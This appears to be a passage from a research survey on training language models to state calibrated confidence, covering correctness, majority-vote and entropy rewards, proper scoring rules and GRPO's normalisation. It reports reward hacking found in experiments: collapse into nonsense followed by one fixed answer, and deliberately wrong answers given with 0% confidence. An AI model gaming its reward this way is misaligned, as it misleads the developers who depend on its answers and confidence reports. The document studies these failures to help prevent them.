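The denominator is now greater than 1 for any uncertain belief, so the report moves towards 50%. With λ = 1, a 70% belief is reported as 61%, a 90% belief as 79% and a 99% belief as 97%. A report of 50% is the only one whose reward never varies, since it loses 0.25 whatever happens.

This penalty trains underconfidence, which a developer can repair more easily than the first kind of exaggeration because different beliefs still produce different reports. A correction fitted on other questions could restore the honest probabilities.

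Two other techniques sound similar to a variance penalty but work differently. Some training methods divide each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that this produced overconfident forecasts in its experiments. Other methods lower the reward where the reward model's score is uncertain, regardless of how uncertain the answering model is about its answer.

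### Rewarding correct samples

Many training rewards contain no probability at all. The model gives an answer and earns one point if it is right. Let s be the probability that the model samples A, which it believes is 70% likely to be right. Its expected reward is

0.7s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.4s.

This is a straight line, so the reward keeps rising until the model answers A every time. Like the airline's refund agent, the model then has an expected accuracy of 70% instead of 58%. For a 51% belief, the line is 0.49 + 0.02s, which is much flatter but also highest at s = 1. After enough training, beliefs of 51% and 99% would both produce ten identical answers.

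Giving the most likely answer every time isn't dishonest if the model also states its confidence. But an evaluator who relies on repeated runs can no longer detect any doubt. Semantic entropy, for example, would be zero on both questions.

Some developers add an entropy bonus, which keeps some variation in the samples, but no single bonus gives the right amount at every level of confidence. If the bonus is 0.47 times the entropy of the answers, a model that is 70% confident in an answer maximizes its reward by sampling that answer 70% of the time, but a model that is 90% confident maximizes its reward by sampling it only 85% of the time.

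### Calibration after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a well-known example of lost calibration. Before post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, GPT-4's probabilities for the options in a multiple-choice exam closely matched how often those options were right, but the match was much worse afterwards. A reward for right answers could produce this result even if the model still had accurate internal estimates of how likely each answer was to be right, because the model would learn to put nearly all its probability on the most likely option.

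Researchers have since found the same loss in many other models. Nakkiran and colleagues found it in a set of more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and the version trained to imitate example responses were both better calibrated than the version further trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

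This comparison suggests that post-training itself is not the cause. Imitation, like pretraining, uses a proper score (the log score of each token), but DPO does not. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that DPO gave the worst calibration of the methods it compared.

Rewards for correct answers can have a similar effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correctness. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. On AIME 2024, a difficult US school mathematics competition, a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

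Stated confidence can become uninformative too. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that a model trained only on correctness stated between 85% and 100% confidence on every question in every dataset. Its reward didn't depend on the confidence it stated, so training encouraged neither exaggeration nor accuracy. Asking a model for a probability may still be better than reading its internal probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites 2023 evidence that stated confidence was better calibrated in instruction-tuned models, although later work found that it also tended to be too high.

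The most direct test of an entropy penalty comes from Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to solve mathematics problems and compared the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its correct and incorrect responses. Ordinary training raised both and narrowed the gap between them, so the model became more confident and its confidence became a weaker indicator of whether it was right. A small entropy penalty made both problems worse. A small entropy bonus reduced them, and doubling the bonus reduced them further.

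Jin and colleagues also tested whether the model had to lose entropy to improve. They adjusted the bonus during training to keep entropy near its starting level, and the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose above that of the model trained without the bonus. This shows that a developer can improve accuracy without eliminating variation. They measured confidence as the average token probability, which also depends on wording, so we can't tell from it how well either model would express uncertainty.

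### Rewarding agreement instead of accuracy

A reward for correctness needs an answer key. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the key with a vote. Their model wrote 64 answers to each question, the most common answer was presumed correct, and each answer that matched it earned one point, whether or not it was right.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what such a reward does. Developers usually add a penalty, with weight β, for moving far from the model's previous behaviour. If each round of training fully maximised the reward minus this penalty, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), though real updates go only part of the way. With β = 1, a starting probability of 40% would rise to 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three.

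He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability converges to 1, assuming that the majority answer never changes and that each update makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result, which holds whether the answer is right or wrong.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. On 60 of them, it gives the right answer in 60% of its samples. On the other 40, it gives the right answer in 20% of its samples and the same wrong answer in 50%. Overall, 44% of its samples are right. If training on votes removes all the variation, the model gets 60 questions right every time and the other 40 wrong every time, so its accuracy rises to 60%.

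A user could have gotten the same 60% accuracy without any training by asking the original model each question many times and taking the most common answer. The level of agreement would also have been informative, because the most common answer made up 56% of the original samples on average, close to its 60% accuracy. After training, agreement is 100% on every question, including the 40 that the model gets wrong.

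### The case for training on agreement

Real models have improved by more than this example allows. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the AIME 2024 questions without the answers, and its accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Across four tests, with separate training on each, average accuracy rose from 31.1% to 54.9%. Trained models also did better than a majority vote of the original model's answers, and came close to models trained with the answer key. However, the score on GPQA's science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

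Minimizing entropy is another way, besides voting, to train a model without an answer key. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) used low entropy as the only reward and found better results across several model families and five benchmarks. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025), training on a single unlabelled example gave results comparable to reinforcement learning with large-scale supervision. These methods are attractive because expert answers are expensive, and some new problems may have no known answer.

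Part of the gain has little to do with knowledge. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* acknowledges that Qwen's mathematics models often start with scores near zero because they do not follow the instructions for presenting an answer. Learning the format then raises their scores a great deal. *No Free Lunch* (2025) found that rewards of this kind helped pretrained models early in training but did little for models already trained to follow instructions.

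Learning can also carry over from one question to another. He et al. trained a small model separately on six problems, using low entropy as the reward. The sample with the highest reward was usually wrong, but the model learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. When they trained it separately on each of 25 problems and then tested it on the same problem, its most likely answer went from wrong to right on two, went from right to wrong on one, and stayed right or stayed wrong on the other 22.

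*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) reports that rewarding a model for confidence in its own answers improved its calibration without reducing its accuracy. The tests included fairly easy questions, such as the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K.

A likely explanation is that some models start out underconfident on such questions. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when pretrained models reasoned step by step on GSM8K, the most common answer was nearly always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples. If 60% of samples agree on answers that are right 95% of the time, training for more agreement brings confidence closer to accuracy. The same training would increase overconfidence where the share of samples that agree is already higher than the accuracy of their answers.

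### How the gains turn into collapse

The risk can appear later in training. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for agreeing with the majority of its own 32 answers. On two sets of mathematics problems, the best results matched those of training with an answer key. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply.

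The reward jumped as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, nearly regardless of the question. This maximizes the reward, since a model that always gives the same answer is always consistent. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of questions with known answers to decide when to stop training, because the reward keeps rising while accuracy collapses.

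He and colleagues tested whether better settings would prevent this by tuning five rewards based on agreement or confidence. Nearly all settings eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable ones ended in collapse after about 1,000 steps. Rewards for agreement and for one measure of token confidence failed slowly. A reward for the probability of the whole response made the answers very short, since each extra token lowers that probability. Rewards for low average entropy made the model repeat itself, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

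*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) describes a small model that produced the same character for every prompt after a few updates with a reward for low entropy. The model had almost no uncertainty as measured by entropy.

The number of training problems also matters. He et al. found that training stayed stable for 600 steps with 128 problems or fewer, but with 512 or more the model learned to exploit the reward. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes this to changes that affect every answer in the same way, such as a preference for a particular number. Such a shared change increases agreement on all the problems at once, while a change that helps with one problem increases it only there, so the shared change has a greater advantage as the set grows. In the experiments, removing the shared change prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse.

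Small sets make collapse less likely, but they do not correct a wrong majority. In one test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which almost every majority answer was wrong. Those answers stayed wrong, though the model's results on other tests improved. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a worse outcome for a small Qwen model trained on AIME 2025, which has 30 problems. Its majority answers were nearly all wrong from the start, and by the end almost all its samples agreed and its accuracy was zero.

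Another way to avoid collapse is to check answers against something outside the model. In a study by He and colleagues, a model solved puzzles by combining given numbers to reach a target. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic. The researchers had the model judge its own solutions, and the reward became less accurate for a while as the model learned to produce wrong solutions that passed its own checks. The reward's accuracy then recovered, and the share of puzzles solved kept rising.

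### Keeping stated confidence separate from the vote

A developer may accept that the samples will become uniform and train the model to state its confidence separately. The result depends on where the confidence target comes from. *TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared two targets that need no answer key. In both cases, an answer earned a point for matching the majority, and a Brier reward scored the stated confidence against the target.

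Suppose the most common answer appears in 40% of samples. One method treats that answer as correct and sets the confidence target to 100%. The other sets the target to the answer's share of the samples, which is 40%. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024 after training on the same questions without their answers.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 0.739 |
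| Majority answer treated as correct | 26.7% | 0.595 |
| Share of samples as the confidence target | 28.3% | 0.065 |

Both methods used the Brier score, which is proper, but a proper score rewards an honest probability only for the event being scored. Treating the majority answer as correct teaches the model to predict whether its answer will match the majority. As training makes the samples more alike, the probability of a match approaches 100%, even where the answers are wrong.

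The share of samples would rise in the same way if the developer kept remeasuring it on the latest version of the model. Zhang and colleagues therefore recorded the shares before training and gave the new shares from each pass through the questions a weight of only 1% when updating them. After ten passes, the original shares still have about 90% of the weight. The model can learn to give its leading answer more often while its confidence target stays close to the original 40%.

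On SimpleQA, the same model answered only 2.4% of questions correctly after training, up from 1.4%, but its ECE fell from 0.912 to 0.081, so its average stated confidence must have been below 11%. The chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 48%, about what random numbers would give, to 73%, so the model had not simply learned to give the same low number every time.

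The method still assumes that agreement among the original samples indicates accuracy. Zhang and colleagues show that the error in the training objective is at most twice the average gap between an answer's share of the samples and its real chance of being right. That gap can be large when the model consistently makes the same mistake. If all 32 samples from the original model give the same wrong birthday, the confidence target is 100%.

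## Training with a proper score as the reward

A reward for right answers or for agreement gives a model no reason to state its doubt accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* adds that reason with RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and its confidence q that the answer is right. Its reward is one point for a right answer or zero for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss of q in either case.

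If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The model does best by reporting q = p, which gives it an average reward of p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If it believes that A is 70% likely and B is 30% likely, "A, 70%" gets 0.49 on average and "B, 30%" gets 0.09. Training on this reward still pushes the model to answer A every time, so its answers stop varying between samples. But its stated confidence lets even someone who asks only once see its doubt.

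This reward may weaken the incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A reward for correctness alone would add 0.10 in both cases.

### Why the model also needs a point for being right

The Brier score doesn't work as the only reward, because a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is −p(1 − p), where p is its probability of being right, and this is highest when p is 0 or 1. In the RLCR experiments, a model that was already right 63% of the time learned from this reward to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy fell to zero while its calibration became perfect.

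The reward for a right answer also has to be large enough to make an honest attempt worthwhile. If a right answer earns λ points, an honest attempt earns λp − p(1 − p) on average, which is negative whenever p is below 1 − λ. If λ is 0.5, a model that is less than 50% sure scores better by giving a deliberately wrong answer. If λ is 1, an honest attempt never earns less than zero on average.

The log score fails even with a full point. A model that is 30% sure and says so can expect

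0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 = −0.31,

while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. An honest attempt becomes the better choice only when the model is at least about 65% sure. *Beyond Binary Rewards* proves that any proper score will work if there is a limit to how much more it penalises a given report when the answer is right than when it is wrong. The point for a right answer must be at least as large as that limit. The log score has no limit unless the developer restricts the reports. If they must lie between 0.1% and 99.9%, a right answer would have to earn about 7 points.

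The researchers tested this with a guessing game. A model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong, and report 0% confidence. When trained with the Brier version, the model predicted correctly 34.4% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. When trained with the log version, it answered −1 almost every time, so its accuracy was zero even though its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect zero.

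The log version did not collapse on ordinary questions, where its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. The researchers believe the danger depends on the data and the model's size. The guessing game made the loophole easy to find, because the prompt mentioned it and most predictions were very uncertain.

### What RLCR achieved

In the main experiments, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on either mathematics problems or HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs the model needed for a third of the HotpotQA training questions, and both for another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested each model on the subject it was trained on and on five or six datasets from other subjects.

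| Training | Accuracy, own subject | ECE, own subject | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
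| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy on either training subject. On other subjects, training for correctness alone made calibration worse than before training, while RLCR roughly halved calibration error.

The reward accounts for most of this improvement. RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence, but prompting the correctness-trained model to do the same lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis.

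Another model, trained with a reward that gave half a point for abstaining, had an ECE of 0.31 when it had to answer and state a confidence. This is probably because a single threshold does not teach a model to distinguish 60% confidence from 95%.

The averages over other subjects include large errors in both directions. The model trained on HotpotQA answered 12% of SimpleQA's questions correctly with an ECE of 0.34, so it must have been overconfident there. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it was right 91% of the time with an ECE of 0.30, so it must have been underconfident. The correctness-trained model had an ECE of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, but only because its confidence is nearly 100% on everything and this test was easy.

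Researchers can also check a model's confidence without an answer key. If a question has only one right answer, the confidence a model gives to its different answers should add up to no more than 100%. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals clustered around 100%. On unfamiliar subjects, its totals often exceeded 100%, though by less than those of the correctness-trained model.

### Training only the confidence

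*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses another method to stop a model from sabotaging its answers. The model answers a question, then states its confidence from 0 to 10 in a separate step, and training rewards only that second step. This made the log score safe to use, with a limit on extreme reports to avoid infinite losses. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, stayed at 63%.

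Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, dispensed with reinforcement learning. After the model answers, their program reads the probability it assigns to each possible confidence figure from 0 to 100. The loss is the average Brier loss of those figures, weighted by their probabilities:

Σ (probability of stating c) × (c − y)²,

where c is the confidence as a fraction and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Li and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to put all the probability on the figure closest to the true chance of being right.

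This loss also penalises report noise. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. A model that always states 70% has an expected loss of 0.21, while one that states 60% half the time and 80% half the time has an expected loss of 0.22. If the program scored only the average of the figures, both models would get 0.21, and training would not push the second to become steadier.

Reinforcement learning estimates the same average loss from a few samples, whereas ConfTuner calculates it directly. Training ConfTuner on 2,000 questions took four minutes on four Nvidia A40 processors. Each *Rewarding Doubt* run took seven days on one A40, though on different data from ConfTuner's. The table shows the ECE before and after training. For ConfTuner, the last column is the average over four other datasets.

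| Method and model | Trained on | ECE there | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding Doubt, Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.35 → 0.02 | MedQA 0.45 → 0.11, CommonsenseQA 0.28 → 0.29 |
| ConfTuner, Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
| ConfTuner, Ministral 8B | HotpotQA | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 |
| ConfTuner, Qwen2.5 7B | HotpotQA | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 |

On CommonsenseQA, the model became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, even though its ECE did not change. The chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 54% to 64%, an improvement that no later correction of the confidence scores could have achieved.

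ConfTuner also improved the calibration of confidence expressed in words. When Li and colleagues asked their Llama model to express its uncertainty, it wrote phrases such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken". GPT-4o then estimated the confidence each phrase implied. The average ECE of those estimates was 0.15, compared with 0.11 for stated percentages and 0.19 for the untrained model's phrases.

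Researchers disagree about whether to train answers and confidence together. According to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the method in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* updates reasoning and confidence separately because updates for accuracy and calibration can conflict when one reward drives both. The RLCR researchers found some evidence for joint training. When they used the Brier score to train only the analysis and confidence of a correctness-trained model, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. They suggest that training for correctness may have left the model with too little variation to learn from.

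### When the confidence does not move

Lack of variation may explain why RLCR works less well on some newer models. In the RLCR researchers' test on Qwen3-8B, the ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.34 to 0.23. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports a failed attempt with a similar reward on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Over 437 training steps, the model's average confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. These runs were only lightly tuned, so better settings might have worked.

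Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They sampled answers from three models before training and found that fewer than 5% came with a confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward a low confidence level only when the model states one. They prove that the expected push towards or away from any confidence level is at most proportional to how often the model already states it. If a model states 95% in 99 out of 100 samples, the reward for honesty has little effect at first, however wrong the 95% is.

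In an RLCR run on Qwen3-8B, calibration error fell, but the model became no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. It had mostly shifted its confidence among a few high values until the average matched its accuracy. From an easier mathematics test to a harder one, accuracy dropped by 39.1% and average confidence by only 9.7%.

Their remedy is to train the model by imitation before the reinforcement learning. The model writes 50 responses to each question, and each response gets a target halfway between the question's success rate and its own correctness. If the model solves a question 70% of the time, a right response gets a target of 85% and a wrong one gets 35%, so the average target is still 70%. They then choose equal numbers of examples for every target value, so the model learns to use the whole scale. Across 16 benchmarks, this stage improved both calibration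 and the separation of right from wrong answers for all five reinforcement-learning methods they tried.

A model that can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones might learn to state 85% confidence on some runs and 35% on others. This report noise would be useful at this stage because it produces different reports to compare using the proper score. If a developer trained away all report noise first, the model could get stuck on the wrong figure.

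### Does it matter which proper score?

Every strictly proper score has the same best report, but a model in training never reaches it exactly. Turtel and colleagues compared five scores by using them to train GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. They trained it on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and tested it on another 965. The log score was safe to use here because the model only forecast the event and so could not sabotage its answer.

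Besides the Brier, log and spherical scores, they tried two beta scores. Like every proper score, a beta score is a weighted total over decision thresholds, and its two parameters determine the weights. Beta(1,1) weights all thresholds equally, which gives the Brier score. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts 90% of its weight on thresholds between 30% and 70%. The last column shows how often the model gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not.

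| Training score | Brier score | ECE | Correctly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.110 | 72.5% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 75.1% |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 74.1% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 73.5% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 73.7% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 73.7% |

About 28.5% of the test events happened, so always predicting this base rate would give a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model beat that score by 0.018 and the best trained models beat it by 0.039, so training more than doubled the advantage over the base rate.

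Beta(8,8) barely improved calibration, probably because it gives almost no weight to thresholds below 10%, so forecasts of 1% and 10% earn nearly the same reward. Most of the events did not happen, and a good forecaster would give many of them low probabilities. Although the score was strictly proper, it gave the model little extra reward for getting those probabilities right.

Turtel and colleagues then divided each improvement into reduced bias, better information and reduced noise, using the model of Satopää and colleagues. The figures are percentages of the untrained model's Brier score, and a negative figure means training made that part worse.

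| Training score | Reduced bias | Better information | Reduced noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

The models trained with the Brier and log scores had almost the same average results because the Brier-trained model's forecasts contained more information about what would happen but also more noise. Taking the median of five forecasts reduced the Brier-trained model's loss by 0.004 and the log-trained model's by 0.003, as one would expect if the Brier-trained model had more noise to remove. The log-trained model may therefore be better for anyone who acts on single forecasts.

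These comparisons mostly rest on one training run per score. When Turtel and colleagues trained three models with the log score and three with the Brier score, the log-trained models had a slightly better average even on the Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662. Both groups ranked the events equally well. The small differences in average scores are therefore not a reason to choose one scoring rule over another, although the differences in information and noise persisted across the three runs. The models also wrote very different amounts, from about 360 tokens per forecast with the spherical score to 2,700 with Beta(8,8), so they differed in more than their training score.

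A proper score can also teach a model to look for better evidence. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, another open-weight model, to search a news archive and forecast the same event on several dates before the outcome was known. They show that the expected loss beyond the best possible forecast has two parts, one from missing evidence and one from misreporting what the evidence supports. Training reduced the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on events the model had not seen. (They add the squared errors for every possible outcome, so these figures are on a larger scale than Turtel and colleagues'.) When they swapped the evidence gathered by the trained and untrained models, they found that training had improved both searching and reporting.

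### How group normalization undoes a proper score

A developer can choose a proper score and still train overconfidence, because the training algorithm may change the reward before using it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. This is harmless because it shifts every reward in the group by the same amount, but the standard version then divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

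Suppose a model believes that an event is 70% likely, and it reports 60% in one sample and 80% in another. The table shows the Brier reward for each report before and after GRPO adjusts it.

| Outcome | Reward for 60% | Reward for 80% | 60% after division | 80% after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70%) | −0.16 | −0.04 | −1 | +1 |
| Event does not happen (30%) | −0.36 | −0.64 | +1 | −1 |
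| Average | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and two sampled answers report 60% and 80%. Both reports are 10 points off, so their expected Brier scores are equal. The 80% report wins by a small margin when the event happens and loses by a larger one when it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation of the two scores makes every win and loss the same size, so the 80% report comes out ahead by winning 70% of the time. By the same reasoning, 90% would beat 80%, and 99% would beat 90%. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) confirms that with two samples the division keeps only the sign of the difference. The division therefore recreates the single-winner contest, in which forecasters gain by exaggerating.

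Larger groups keep some information about the size of each win, but the bias remains. Bereket and Leskovec show that the division gives less weight to whichever outcome makes the group's rewards vary more. If the reports cluster around 70%, Brier rewards vary more when the event does not happen, so the algorithm gives too little weight to the cases that should discourage exaggeration.

For a large group of similar reports, the model trains towards odds equal to the odds it believes multiplied by the odds it currently reports. If it believes and reports 70%, both odds are 7 to 3, and their product is 49 to 9, or 84%. Once it reports 84%, the target moves to 93%, and this continues until the model reports certainty. The log score leads to the same formula, so switching to it would not help.

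Bereket and Leskovec tested this first with 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own chance of a "yes". A very simple model learned to choose a probability between 1% and 99% for each category, with the log score as its reward. Under standard GRPO, it chose 99% for every category where "yes" was more likely than "no" and 1% for every category where it was less likely. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Accuracy was 75% in both cases.

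They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from real experiments in which biologists had reduced the activity of a gene. The model had to predict the chance that this would strongly affect a particular pattern of activity in the cell. On genes it had not seen in training, its ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, while its accuracy was 67% and 68%. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem, but monitoring the proper score would have revealed it, because the reward on validation questions began to fall early in the standard run.

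The remedy is to subtract the average and leave out the division. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out and Proximal Policy Optimization also produced well-calibrated models in the gene experiment. The first subtracts the average reward of the other responses, and the second subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward. RLCR and the methods of Turtel and colleagues and of Ye and colleagues all leave out the division.

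With more than two possible outcomes, the distortion is harder to predict. Ye and colleagues show that it may make forecasts too sharp or too flat, or move probability from one outcome to another. In their experiments too, the division worsened the proper scores and hardly changed how often the outcome given the highest probability was right.

The problem should be smaller when a group contains both right and wrong answers, because the algorithm divides all the rewards in that group by the same number. The problem returns when the model gives the same answer in every sample, because the whole group is then right or wrong together. Wang and colleagues include this division in their description of GRPO, so it may have contributed to the high confidence that persisted in their runs.

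### New subjects and harder questions

None of these methods has been shown to make a model trained on one kind of question well calibrated on every other kind. The RLCR researchers say that calibration error is often high in absolute terms outside the training subject. Calibration can also vary with difficulty within a subject. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with RLCR had an ECE of 0.04 on a mathematics test where it was 93% accurate, and 0.22 on AIME 2024, where it was 38% accurate.

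A proper score rewards the right probability on the training questions, but the model can reach it by using clues that work only on those questions. Yax and colleagues found that confidence on unfamiliar topics tends to follow consistency rather than accuracy, which suggests one way the training could fail to carry over to new topics. A developer should therefore keep whole subjects and difficulty levels out of training and report the proper score on each separately.

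The experiments also leave out the largest models. *Rewarding Doubt* and *ConfTuner* trained models with no more than 9 billion parameters, and the two forecasting studies used models with a little over 100 billion. Larger models may have better internal signals of their own accuracy, but they may also be better at finding loopholes in a reward.

### Answers that nobody can check

A model trained with a proper score learns to predict the outcome that the grading program records. One HotpotQA question is about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the answer key lists "Lithuanian-born French". The RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence, and the program marked the answer wrong because it wasn't an exact match. A model trained this way learns the chance that its wording will match the key, which can be lower than the chance that a reasonable person would accept the answer.

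An essay, a piece of advice or a long report may have no answer key. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that another language model, or a reward model trained on human preferences, could grade such answers instead, but they did not test this. If such a judge approved 90% of a model's medical explanations when only 70% were sound, the Brier score would teach the model to state 90% confidence. That would match the judge's approval rate but be 20 points higher than the share of explanations that were sound.

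Experts could check a random sample of the explanations, and the developer could train the model's confidence on only those. This might be affordable, since ConfTuner needed only 2,000 checked answers, but those were short factual answers that were clearly right or wrong. A long explanation may contain nine true claims and one false one, so the experts would first have to decide what a single confidence figure for the whole text should mean.

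## Correcting reward models and judges that prefer confident wording

A reward model can grade answers without an answer key, but it learns to do so from people's choices between pairs of responses. If those people tend to choose confident wording, the reward model will give lower scores to hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", even when the doubt is justified. Language models used as judges can have the same bias.

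### How a rater's choice becomes a reward

A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and chooses one. The reward model gives each response a number, r, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference into the probability that a rater would choose A over B:

P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

With equal rewards, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Developers train the reward model to maximise the logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual choice. This is the log score, so a well-trained reward model's probabilities match how often raters choose each answer, even when bias affects their choices. If two answers differ only in that one is hedged, and raters choose the plain one 55% of the time, the reward model should score the plain one ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20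 higher.

Training a language model on that reward can turn a mild preference into a strong one, even with the usual penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the model's previous behaviour. A reward lead of 0.20 for the plain wording multiplies its odds by e^(0.20/β), or 7.4 when β is 0.1, according to the standard result given in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). A model that previously hedged half of these answers would then hedge only 12% of them.

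### Evidence from reward models

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for this bias in four preference datasets used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The raters preferred plain statements to both hedges and emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, and emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in the rejected texts.

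The reward model's preference was much stronger. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, followed by openings such as "I think it's". The average reward was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged openings implies that raters would choose the plain version 99.7% of the time. These short responses differ from the training texts, which may explain part of the gap.

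Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias towards stated confidence. They took pairs of identical responses and added a confidence score between 7 and 10 to one and between 0 and 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when raters had originally rejected the response.

Newer reward models still have this bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on four sets of questions, comparing "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". The models preferred a right answer to a plainly stated wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when the right answer was hedged. The drop was 9.4 points for the OpenAssistant model from the 2024 study and 23 to 31 points for the four newer models. When the hedged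 and plain versions gave the same wrong answer, the models preferred the hedged one less than half the time in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

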